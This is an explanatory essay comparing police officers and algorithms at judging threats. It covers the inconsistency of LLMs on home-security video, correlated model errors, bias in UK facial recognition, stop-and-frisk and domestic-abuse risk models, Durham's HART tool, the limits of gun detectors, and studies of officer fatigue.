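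Jain and colleagues gave three models of the time up to ten still frames from each video. They asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times, at low temperatures.

| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Recommended the police | Recommended the police when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
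| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43.0% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up about four fifths of its responses to the question about the police.

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police for nearly half the videos. In one example, when asked whether a crime was happening, GPT-4 answered that a man at a door was simply checking some papers. When asked whether to call the police, it answered that he seemed to be looking through someone else's mail and that the homeowner should call them. Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency.

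The two answers can be consistent, since a resident may sensibly call the police about a man trying door handles before he has stolen anything. This defence doesn't work for the papers, because GPT-4 described the same frames in two incompatible ways. It is also a weak defence of Claude, whose recommendations depended much less on whether the video showed a crime than the other two models' did.

Each model was more consistent with itself than with the others. Repeated runs on the same video disagreed 0.8 per cent of the time for GPT-4, 5.4 per cent for Claude and 9.9 per cent for Gemini. Different models disagreed on between 30 and 77 per cent of videos, depending on the pair. Whether a homeowner was advised to call the police would therefore have depended heavily on which company's model the camera used.

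The study found no sign that the models recommended calling the police more often for people with darker skin. But GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in neighbourhoods with more White residents, after adjusting for the person's activity, the time of day and other factors. The researchers had not told the models where the videos came from, so the models must have responded to something visible in the frames that was associated with the neighbourhood. A test that changed only the person's skin colour would not have detected this difference.

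These models are now old, and no one seems to have published a repetition with models from 2025 or 2026. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the man with the papers as its example. In the closest newer test, *From Weapons to Events* (2026), Mustafa and Husain ran four systems, three of them built on 2026 models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 27 published recordings from British officers' body cameras. The footage did not adequately support between 13.6 and 29.5 per cent of the events that the systems reported. Mustafa and Husain ran each system once and did not ask whether anyone should call the police, so their results show that newer systems still misdescribe police video, but not whether the systems' advice would fit their descriptions.

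### When the same mistake happens everywhere

An officer who mistakes a cordless drill for a gun endangers the people he meets, while a gun detector with the same fault would raise false alarms wherever it was installed. Statisticians call the detector's errors correlated, meaning that when one installation gets a case wrong, the others tend to get it wrong too.

Suppose 1,000 harmless people each walk past 50 cameras, and each camera has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. There will be about 500 false alarms whatever software the cameras run. If the cameras make their mistakes independently, about 395 different people set off an alarm, most of them only once. If all the cameras run the same program, and it reacts to something that ten of the people always carry, such as a plumber's drill, those ten set off an alarm at every camera because of what they carry, not by chance.

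Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, discussed a version of this problem in hiring and lending, where an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm may be rejected everywhere. Raghavan has since argued that this worry is often overstated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people out of work as different algorithms would. Once the top-ranked applicant has taken a job at one firm, the applicant ranked second may be ranked first at the next.

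This answer does not carry over well to police alerts, because their number is not fixed. A camera can flag the plumber no matter how many other people it has flagged. Alerts depend on a threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that when the threshold is fixed, an applicant is more likely to be hired somewhere if firms use different algorithms. By the same reasoning, a person whom one detector wrongly flags is more likely to pass the next camera without an alert if that camera runs different software.

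Correlated errors also weaken second opinions. If two judges each make a mistake on a fraction *e* of cases, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, both are wrong on a fraction *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 10 per cent, two independent judges are both wrong in 1 per cent of cases. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 5.5 per cent, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10 per cent, which means the second judge catches none of the first judge's mistakes.

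A second opinion from another company's model may help less than expected, because different companies' models can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs were different. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, though some models may have seen some of the answers in training.

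Part of this agreement may reflect the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as too much depends on the comparison, since models that all fail on hard questions will look alike even if nothing else connects them. People also fall for the same trick questions. None of these tests involved judging whether someone was dangerous. On questions about danger, the home-security models often disagreed, while nine of the 11 dispatch models leaned the same way about the bag in the subway. How far models from different companies would make the same mistakes in police work is still uncertain.

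Officers' errors are not fully independent either, since a bad lesson at an academy reaches everyone who attends it. Still, the officers in Baldwin's scenario did not all make the same mistake. Disagreement among officers can alert a supervisor that something is wrong. Identical copies of a program give no such warning, because they share the same bias and have no random variation to make them disagree.

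### Finding a fault once and correcting it

Hedden and Raghavan reply that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. This reply applies better to policing. A laboratory can test one program on thousands of cases, measure any fault and replace the program everywhere, which nobody can do with a department of officers.

British police software provides a rough test of this reply. It identifies people and does not judge whether they are dangerous, but it is a single program with a known fault. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), all UK forces use one algorithm to compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the algorithm.

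The laboratory found large differences in false-positive rates between groups at some settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives rates of 0.04 per cent for White people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, rising to 9.9 per cent for Black women. A single force could not easily have measured these differences from its own cases, which supports the first half of the reply.

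The correction took much longer. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) dates the first findings to March 2024. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police raised the threshold for a match that year to reduce the bias, then reversed the change a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The Home Office did not publish the results until December 2025. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about half a million searches between the first findings and publication.

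By then the Home Office had bought a replacement, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. But in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter sent in March, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights inferred that forces outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm. He also asked whether police would have to use the new one's unbiased settings. Later that year, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, said that police had taken steps on algorithm bias but needed to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reads the inspectors' full report as confirming that police were still using an algorithm they knew to be biased.

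Raising the threshold took effect at once, so the delay was not mainly technical. Investigators wanted leads, and the setting that reduced the bias gave them fewer. The owner of a gun detector or a dispatch model would face a similar choice whenever correcting a bias meant missing more real threats.

Replacing a program can also create new inconsistencies. A new version may correct the fault that prompted the change but also give different answers on cases that nobody meant to alter. To check whether its system still treats like cases alike, a police force has to keep its old test cases and rerun them after every update, varying both the wording and the person's group.

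## Accuracy: officers and machines on the same cases

To find out whether officers or machines are right more often, researchers need cases that both have judged and whose outcomes are known. Few studies have such cases. The largest ones that do concern decisions that allow more time than a shooting, such as whether to stop a man who may be carrying a knife or how much protection to offer a victim.

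A machine with a lower threshold for flagging people than an officer will catch more dangerous people, even if it is no better at distinguishing them from others. The comparison is therefore fairest when both flag the same number of cases.

### Weapon stops in New York

Between 2008 and 2012, New York police recorded 2.9 million stops under the stop-and-frisk policy. In about 760,000 of them, the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) estimated how likely each of these stops was to turn up a weapon, given what the officer knew just before making it.

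Researchers fitted a statistical model to 301,513 police stops from 2009 and 2010. Its inputs came from the form officers complete after a stop, which records the place, the time, the person's age, sex, race and build, and the officer's reasons, such as a "suspicious bulge" or "furtive movements". They then tested the model on 288,158 stops from the next two years.

Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3 per cent of those later stops. According to the model, 43 per cent of the stops had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a weapon. When Goel and colleagues ranked the stops by predicted chance, the top 6 per cent contained half of all the weapons, and the top 58 per cent contained 90 per cent of them. About one in four stops in the top 6 per cent produced a weapon, compared with about one in 60 of the rest. Guns were much rarer than knives, and in a separate model for guns alone,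 95 per cent of stops had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one.

Officers also became more selective without the model. After several court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the policy, weapon stops fell from 33,683 in the last four months of 2012 to 3,985 in the same months of 2013. The share of stops that produced a weapon rose from 3 to 11 per cent, although officers found fewer than half as many weapons. Goel and colleagues estimate that 17 per cent of the 3,985 stops ranked highest by the model would have produced a weapon. This is the closest the study comes to comparing officers and the model at an equal number of stops. The model still does better, but by much less than the comparison with the officers' earlier 3 per cent suggests.

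The model also revealed differences in the officers' threshold for stopping people. Officers found weapons on 2.5 per cent of the Black people they stopped and 11 per cent of the White people. Much of this gap arose because police made many low-yield stops in mostly Black and Hispanic areas. But even when Goel and colleagues compared Black and White people in similar circumstances, the rates were 2.5 and 3.8 per cent, which suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence.

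A much simpler rule did nearly as well as the full model. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, one for the sights or sounds of a crime and none for "furtive movements", then compares the total with a threshold for the area. Officers following it would have found half the weapons with 8 per cent of the stops. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from ignoring weak clues, which officers could learn to do without a computer.

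The main weakness is that officers filled in the forms afterwards. An officer who has just found a knife may be more likely to tick "suspicious object", the clue with the most weight in the simple rule. If so, the model was partly predicting the result from a description that the result had influenced, and it would do worse on the street.

### Domestic abuse calls in Greater Manchester

Most police forces in England and Wales have used a procedure called DASH for domestic abuse. The officer who attends asks the victim 27 questions and grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. The officer is supposed to use judgement, not just add up the answers. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared these grades with what happened over the following year, using calls to Greater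 Manchester Police.

A high grade counted as a prediction that police would record another incident between the same two people that involved a sexual offence or violence with injury. Such injuries ranged from a graze to permanent disability. Police recorded such an incident after 11.8 per cent of calls.

Grogger and colleagues set aside about 16,200 calls for testing. Officers had given a high grade to 11.2 per cent of the calls that preceded further violence and to 8.2 per cent of those that did not. If one call of each kind were picked at random, the officers' grades would rank the pair correctly 51.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The New York model scored 83 per cent on the same measure, though it was predicting something different.

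The officers predicted the outcome correctly in 82.3 per cent of all calls. A rule that predicted no violence for anybody would have been correct in 88.2 per cent, but would have left every victim without protection. When an event is rare, predicting that it will not happen generally raises overall accuracy.

The machine was a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and takes a majority vote. Grogger and colleagues fitted one to the questionnaire, one to the couple's police records over the previous two years, and one to both. They set each to accept about ten false alarms for every miss. The table gives the results; the percentages for the forests are calculated from the published error rates.

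| Judge | Calls flagged | Violent repeats missed, of about 1,900 | Flagged calls that preceded violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high grade | 8.5% | 1,702 | 16% |
| Forest, questionnaire | about 50% | 634 | about 16% |
| Forest, police records | about 45% | 587 | about 18% |
| Forest, both | about 43% | 561 | about 19% |

The forests missed about a third as many violent repeats as the officers did, but they flagged at least five times as many calls, so much of their advantage came from a lower threshold. When Grogger and colleagues limited the questionnaire forest to the same number of flags as the officers, violence followed about 11 per cent of the calls it left unflagged, compared with 11.5 per cent of those the officers left unflagged.

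The officers still compare poorly with the program in the table. They gave a high grade to only one call in 12, so those should have been the clearest cases. Yet violence followed no larger a share of those calls than of the half of all calls that the program flagged.

Grogger and colleagues suggest several reasons why the officers did worse than the machines. An officer has to weigh more than two dozen answers at a stressful moment, and some answers that sound alarming add little, or even indicate lower risk, once the others are known. No officer in the data had handled more than 282 domestic abuse calls, and officers may never learn whether their past grades were right. The questionnaire may also be poor. Most similar questionnaires average between 58 and 67 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50, so the machines beat an unusually weak human procedure.

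The comparison may also be unfair to the officers, because a high grade leads to protection for the victim. If the protection works, the violence never happens and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Grogger and colleagues repeated the analysis without the high-risk cases, and the forests performed about as well as before. That result gives some reassurance about the forests, but how many attacks the officers' high grades prevented is still unknown. The records also leave out unreported violence, and harm such as controlling behaviour that an officer might reasonably have considered.

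### Custody officers and Durham's HART model

Durham Constabulary compared officers and a machine more directly. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted people under arrest into three groups by their predicted offending over the next two years. High risk meant a serious offence, such as robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk meant some other new offence, and low risk meant no new offence.

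University of Cambridge researchers built HART with the force (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). It was a random forest fitted to about 104,000 custody events, using 34 facts about each person, mostly about previous offending. Whenever custody officers used it, they also had to record their own forecast.

Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent in a two-year follow-up of people arrested in 2016 and 2017. *Forecasting General Offending in Durham*, a set of slides on the model, reports that 48.5 per cent of people in the earlier data committed a new but non-serious offence within two years. If the later group was similar, neither HART nor the officers did much better than calling everybody moderate risk, which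 would have been about five points less accurate than HART and four less than the officers.

In early results from Oswald and colleagues, 61.4 per cent of officers' forecasts were "moderate", and officers seemed uneasy with either extreme. Officers and HART were about equally accurate overall but agreed on only 55.5 per cent of cases, so they were presumably right about different people.

Thompson gives two other comparisons that favour HART more clearly. Among the people each called low risk, HART was correct for 78.8 per cent and the officers for 66.5 per cent. Of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, HART had reportedly called 89.8 per cent high risk and the officers 81.2 per cent. These last two figures are hard to believe as described, because HART identified only 52.7 per cent of such people in an earlier test on nearly 15,000 custody events, and officers who avoided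 extreme forecasts are unlikely to have identified four fifths of them. The figures may instead be the share of all people correctly classified as "high" or "not high". On that measure, calling everybody in the earlier data "not high" would score about 89 per cent.

HART's designers chose which mistakes it should avoid. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, said the worst error would be a low-risk forecast for someone who turned out to be dangerous. Avoiding that error meant accepting more overestimates of risk. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, counts this deliberate overestimation among the tool's serious flaws. It is a choice of threshold, like the ten-to-one setting in Manchester, but here false alarms harmed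 suspects rather than victims.

The results were preliminary, and Geoffrey Barnes, who reported them, was affiliated with the university that had built the model. Forecasts could also affect outcomes, because people with a moderate forecast could join a programme meant to stop them reoffending. If the programme worked, a correct forecast would become an error. Thompson reports that Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping it up to date and properly supervised took too many resources.

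### Language models on written cases

HART and the Manchester forests could only use facts already sorted into fixed categories, but a language model can read an officer's free-text account. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate police threats, risk and harm*, Halford and Webster (2024) ran what they describe as the first test of this in policing. They gave two versions of ChatGPT 30 invented but realistic scenarios to assess under THRIVE, a British framework that covers threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement.

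GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-3.5, but both needed long and detailed instructions to give accurate answers. Expert practitioners had written and analysed the scenarios, so accuracy in this test meant agreement with experts. The experts could also have been wrong, because the scenarios were invented and had no real outcomes to check their judgements against. Both models are now several generations old.

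*Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two trained human coders on an 18-item protocol for assessing the threat of terrorist violence. This newer comparison has a similar limit, because it was a case study that tested whether the model could apply the protocol as trained people do, not whether it could predict an attack.

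No published study seems to compare serving officers with a 2026 model on the same real cases with known outcomes. Evidence on officers' accuracy alone is also limited. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists a doctoral project, *The accuracy, consistency and effectiveness of police officers' assessment* of threat, harm and risk, which is due to finish in August 2027.

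### The people nobody stopped

The New York figures cover only people whom officers chose to stop, so they cannot show what share of armed people the officers missed. Suppose 10,000 people walk through a square and 50 of them have a knife. Officers stop 100 people and find five knives. Their records show five hits and 95 false alarms, but omit the 45 people with knives who were not stopped.

A model fitted to those 100 stops can help officers decide which of the 100 to skip, but its predictions for the other 9,900 are untested. Goel and colleagues therefore propose using their model only after an officer has decided to make a stop. Used this way, it can prevent false alarms, but it cannot find an armed person whom the officer overlooked.

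Applying the model to everyone in the square would be risky, because the people officers stop are unusual. An officer who sees a bulge under a man's jacket may let him go because the man is unloading tools from a van, a detail the form doesn't record. A bulge may therefore be a good sign of a weapon among the men officers stop but a poor one among all men with bulging jackets.

Outcomes are missing even before this point, because officers do not frisk everyone they stop. In New York they frisked 56 per cent of people across all types of stop. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) fits its weapon model only to stops that included a frisk, because only those show whether the person was armed. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) points out that New York's stops also misrepresent the city's population, partly because police patrol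 some areas more than others. A model built on the stops therefore has the most evidence about the neighbourhoods that police patrol most.

The other studies have a similar problem. The Durham study counted only people who came back into custody, so a "low" forecast looked correct if the person reoffended without being caught. The Manchester study counted only reported violence. Random searches would provide the missing data on weapons, but American constitutional law generally prohibits them.

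### When the machine uses the officer's eyes

The New York model relied on officers' opinions, such as that an object looked suspicious or that a man's movements were furtive, and calculated how much weight each opinion deserved. The study is evidence that software can combine officers' observations better than officers do, but not that software could have made those observations.

The questionnaire forest in Manchester depended on people even more directly, because its inputs included the victim's answers, which an officer had collected, and the officer's own risk grade. The forest based on police records used neither and missed fewer violent repeats. Adding the questionnaire and the grade reduced its misses only from 587 to 561. This is the best evidence in these studies that a machine can do without the judgement of the officer at the scene, though the forest still relied on officers'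 records of earlier incidents.

A model that relies on officers' descriptions can also lose accuracy when the officers change their habits. Goel and colleagues therefore expect that a rule like theirs would need periodic updating. Once officers learn that "suspicious object" is worth three points, some may report suspicious objects more often.

### One gun in 100,000 sightings

Visual gun detection does replace a human observer, at least for the first look. The base rate is also much lower than in any of the comparisons so far. New York officers found a weapon in about one stop in 33, but a school camera may film students carrying phones, umbrellas and musical instruments for years without filming a gun.

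Suppose a camera system records 100,000 sightings of people carrying something, and in one of them the object is a real gun. The system detects 99 per cent of guns and mistakes 0.1 per cent of harmless objects for guns. It will almost certainly catch the real gun, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alerts will be real.

The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

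share of alerts that are real = *πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the base rate, *h* is the share of guns that the detector recognises and *f* is its false-alarm rate. For a given detector, the result depends almost entirely on how common guns are.

| Real guns per 100,000 sightings | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
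| 100 | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The first row would hardly change if the detector recognised every gun. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for half of its alerts there to be real. The invented numbers give about the same share of false alarms as the inspector general found in Baltimore County's schools.

The same arithmetic would apply to an officer with the same error rates who had to judge every object from a single glance. In practice, an officer can walk closer or ask a question before deciding.

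Laboratory results can hide this problem because test sets contain so many guns. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90.2 per cent of the weapons, and 94.3 per cent of its detections were real weapons (its precision). But only 444 of the 2,191 test images had no weapon, so a program that flagged every image would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. In a school corridor, the same program would almost always be wrong. The system also uses a stricter filter and raises an alarm only if a weapon appears in several frames. These steps should reduce false alarms, but the 94.3 per cent figure does not measure how many would remain.

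Grogger and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem, since even their best random forest model was wrong about four fifths of the calls it flagged. They propose giving flagged calls a second, more discriminating test, much as doctors follow a physical breast exam with a mammogram. This works only if the second test has information that the first lacked. When they tried the DASH questions as the second test, it cleared nearly every call, including those that preceded violence.

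### Gun detectors outside the laboratory

Gun detectors should be easier to test than weapon stops, because researchers can have people carry guns past a camera and count the alerts. Few independent results from such tests are public. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. A 2024 paper he co-wrote found little or no evidence that such systems had prevented shootings in places like schools.

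According to *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025), existing detection methods may fail to identify guns in poor footage and unpredictable conditions. A gun often covers very few pixels, the light changes, and many harmless objects have a similar shape.

EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022) describes a school district's test of its own system, in which armed officers walked past several cameras running Omnilert's software. One parking-lot camera produced no detections, even though an officer drew his weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. Another produced two while an officer walked around with a rifle for a long time, both after the morning light had improved. A lobby camera produced seven, but the testers had expected many more. They did not count how often a gun was in view, so the miss rate is unknown. The test is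 also four years old, and the software has presumably changed.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that the public cannot judge these products without their false-alarm and miss rates, which are unpublished. It adds that Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners rather than camera software, refused to sell one to the testing firm IPVM. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through an Evolv scanner and later stabbed a classmate. In 2024, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners can detect.

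The best-known failure of a camera system occurred on 22 January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville. A 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another, then killed himself. Omnilert's system was running but raised no alert because the gun was never in view of the cameras running detection, so the failure had little to do with recognising guns.

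A detector's laboratory score doesn't count guns that never appear in front of a camera running the software. The chance of catching a gun is the chance that it appears in front of such a camera, multiplied by the chance that the software then recognises it. If the first is 60 per cent and the second 99 per cent, the system catches 59 per cent of guns, and perfect recognition would raise that only to 60 per cent. Even a detection in the cafeteria might have come too late. Undark reports a claimed time of under five seconds from the image to the dispatch of officers, who would still have had to reach the school before the 17 seconds were up. Critics of the school's security told Undark that ordinary metal detectors would probably have found the gun at the door.

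Omnilert's vice president of marketing, Blake Mitchell, confirmed the account to Undark, saying that cameras were present but that the student had not brandished the weapon in front of one running gun detection. The company has since advised the district to enable detection on every eligible camera where feasible, and it describes its product as one layer of a school's safety plan. Omnilert's *Comparing the Top AI Weapons Detection Providers* also acknowledges that performance depends heavily on the quality and placement of the cameras. Running detection on more cameras would have improved the odds of detecting the gun at Antioch, but it would also pick up more harmless objects and so produce more false alarms.

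Both companies respond to the complaint about false alarms by pointing to human review. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* adds that many of the company's analysts have police or military backgrounds. In the invented example, analysts who dismissed 95 of the 100 false alarms and passed the real gun would raise the share of real alerts from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number it missed. The spokesperson added, as a point about privacy, that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software finds something. This means the analysts can cancel a false alarm but cannot notice a gun that the software has missed.

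## Fatigue in officers and in the people who watch machines

Error rates measured on rested people in the daytime may be too low for an officer at the end of a run of night shifts, or for someone checking gun alerts at five in the morning. Fatigue is a loss of performance from lack of sleep, long hours or working against the body clock. Suppose an officer sleeps for four hours after a night shift, gets up at noon and meets a man with a knife at five the next morning. She is short of sleep, has been awake for 17 hours and is working when her body promotes sleep. A shorter shift would have reduced her time awake without changing her body clock.

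Researchers often compare time awake with drinking. James, James and Atherley (2023), in *The effects of shift-work schedules on the sleep, health, safety*, cite tests of coordination, alertness and accuracy in which being awake for 17 to 19 hours had about the same effect as a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. After 24 hours awake, the equivalent was 0.10 per cent. Acute stress is a separate problem because it can affect a fully rested officer within seconds. Baldwin and colleagues, for example, reported tunnel vision in their staged shooting.

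### How badly police sleep

*Sleep Quality among Police Officers*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies covering 3,722 officers, found that 51 per cent slept badly (95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 60). Night work seems to make sleep worse. In a study by Fekedulegn and colleagues, which *A Tailored mHealth App for Improving Health and Well-Being Behavioral Transformation* summarises, 44 per cent of officers on day shifts slept poorly, compared with 60 per cent on afternoon shifts and 69 per cent on night shifts.

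James, James and Atherley found higher figures when they surveyed a large police service on the American West Coast in September 2020. Of the 319 respondents, 77.4 per cent slept poorly and 25.7 per cent were excessively sleepy while awake. On a sleepiness scale where 11 or more counts as excessive, night workers averaged 11.3 and everyone else 7.7. Only 27 per cent of those invited responded, and people with sleep problems may have been more willing to take part. The survey also took place during the pandemic, and a quarter of the respondents were civilian staff.

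Night workers in that survey were also more likely to report falling asleep at the wheel on the way home. Driving home is monotonous, though, and an officer who can barely stay awake on an empty road might still judge threats well in a less monotonous situation, such as facing a man with a knife. The surveys therefore don't show how much tiredness affects threat judgement.

### Shooting tests on tired people

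In *Police Officer Fatigue*, Waggoner (2012) tested 30 patrol officers twice in a deadly-force simulator, once in the morning straight after five consecutive night shifts and once at the same time of day after three days off. Testing the same officers at the same hour controlled for differences in skill and age, and for time of day. After the night shifts, officers had more false alarms (p = 0.033) and lower sensitivity (p = 0.018). They also did worse in a driving simulator and on a test of sustained attention.

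The tired officers could have made more false alarms without becoming more willing to shoot. When sensitivity (*d*′) falls and the threshold stays midway between threats and non-threats, false alarms and misses both rise. A drop in *d*′ from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, raises both from 16 to 23 per cent. Waggoner's result is therefore evidence that tired officers are worse at telling threats from non-threats, but weak evidence about their threshold.

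In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, Scullin, Hebl and colleagues (2020) found the opposite pattern after a milder loss of sleep. They randomly assigned 40 young adults to go to bed at 10.30 p.m. or 1.30 a.m. from Monday to Friday, and both groups got up at 7.30 a.m. The early group averaged 7.7 hours of sleep a night and the late group 6.2. On Friday, everyone did the shoot/don't-shoot task.

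The short sleepers had about the same sensitivity (*d*′) as the others but a lower threshold for shooting. On the usual scale, where zero is neutral and negative numbers mean a readiness to shoot, the short sleepers averaged −0.155 and the others −0.025 (p = 0.038). For a person with a *d*′ of 3, a shift of that size would raise false alarms from about 7.0 to 8.9 per cent and cut misses from 6.4 to 4.9 per cent. In the experiment, false alarms were rare and sleep made no significant difference to them.

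Eight of the 20 short sleepers believed they had adapted to less sleep, but they had the lower threshold too. An officer's belief that she is fit to work may therefore be unreliable.

In the study by Scullin and colleagues, extra sleep made participants more cautious only about shooting White men. For Black men, the two groups' thresholds hardly differed (p = 0.79). Scullin and colleagues still argue that correcting sleep loss could save lives, including Black lives. They cite an earlier study by Ma and colleagues, which found that police recruits who slept least were readier to shoot Black men in particular. That study compared people who already slept for different lengths of time, so something else about the short sleepers may explain the result. In a third study, students who stayed up all night shot more unarmed men of both races, and caffeine did not help.

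None of the 40 participants took part as a police officer, and training might protect officers from such small changes. In *Does the “reverse racism effect” withstand the test of police officer fatigue?*, James, James and Vila (2017) tested experienced patrol officers after five consecutive shifts of 10 hours 40 minutes, and again 72 hours after the last shift of a cycle. Fatigue did not significantly change how fast they shot or how likely they were to shoot an unarmed suspect. The team had found in 2016 that officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, and this held whether the officers were tired or rested.

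A large change in sensitivity or threshold would normally alter how often officers shoot unarmed people, so this result counts against a large change in either, unless the two changes cancelled out. James and colleagues call their study the first valid experimental test of fatigue and officers' shooting. Waggoner's study came five years earlier from the same university, with Vila as her adviser. She found more false alarms, but studied only officers coming off night shifts. They may have been more tired, though this is a guess.

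The trade website Police1 describes another study, in which Blake and Cumella compared officers' sleep and work records with the officers' decisions about pictures that experts had already classified. Poor sleep, more time awake, more days worked and night or swing shifts were all associated with less accurate decisions. Like the study of recruits, this one shows only a correlation.

### The shift or the tiredness

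The police study most often quoted on fatigue is about how officers talk to people. In *The impact of work shift and fatigue on police officer response* (James, James and Vila, 2017), 50 officers from one department responded to videos of traffic stops, welfare checks and similar encounters. A researcher watched each officer and chose how the video continued. The encounter stayed calm if the officer did at least three of five things, such as greeting the person, explaining the visit and offering help. If the officer did fewer than three and then made no effort to calm the person down, the person pulled out a weapon and started shooting.

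Officers did six scenarios at the end of a five-shift week and six more on their third day off. Each officer also took a ten-minute reaction test, in which slower responses indicate more fatigue.

| Shift | Officers | Average age | Reaction time | Deadly endings avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 06:00–16:40 | 12 | 49 | 305 ms | 56% |
| Swing, 10:00–20:40 | 14 | 45 | 297 ms | 35% |
| Power, 16:00–02:40 | 9 | 37 | 376 ms | 45% |
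| Grave, 20:00–06:40 | 15 | 37 | 342 ms | 39% |

Day-shift officers did best, but tiredness does not explain the other shifts' results. Swing-shift officers, who also sleep at night, had the fastest reactions and the worst results. Power-shift officers had the slowest reactions and the second-best results.

The comparison within each officer gives a similar result. Officers were slower at the end of the week than after their days off (333 against 316 milliseconds), but no more likely to end up in a shooting (p = 0.59). Reaction time did not predict the outcome either (p = 0.52). The effect therefore came from the shift an officer worked, not from how tired the officer was that day.

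The department assigned the shifts, and senior officers tended to get the day shift, so the groups differed in more than their hours. Older officers did better in the scenarios, though years of service made no difference. James and colleagues also suggest that day work gives officers more practice with calm conversations, and that years of night work cause chronic fatigue that three days off cannot cure. The swing shift's poor results count against the fatigue explanation, because those officers finish before nine in the evening.

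The study doesn't rule out an effect of tiredness, which might have appeared after a harder week. The two tests on each officer differed by only 17 milliseconds, while officers on the two later shifts were about 50 milliseconds slower than those on the two earlier ones. The study also doesn't measure sensitivity or thresholds, because officers were scored on courtesy and reassurance, and the man on the screen became dangerous because of what the officer failed to say.

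The paper tested whether fatigued officers are more likely to escalate encounters and found no support for that hypothesis. Police organisations have nevertheless presented its results as a finding about tiredness. Washington State University's *Study of police officers finds fatigue impacts tactical social interaction* (2016) did so before the full paper appeared. *Fatigue on the Front Lines*, a brief from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, adapts the paper and claims that fatigued officers are significantly more likely to escalate encounters. The National Policing Institute makes a similar claim.

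### Force and complaints in the field

Officers who choose to work long hours may differ from those who go home, so comparing the two groups can mislead. *Shift Structure and Cognitive Depletion* (Ferrazares, 2025), a working paper on Chicago, largely avoids this problem because officers there have little say in which dates they work. They work four nine-hour days and then have two off. The department puts each officer in one of six groups with staggered schedules, so on any date some officers are on their first day and others on their fourth.

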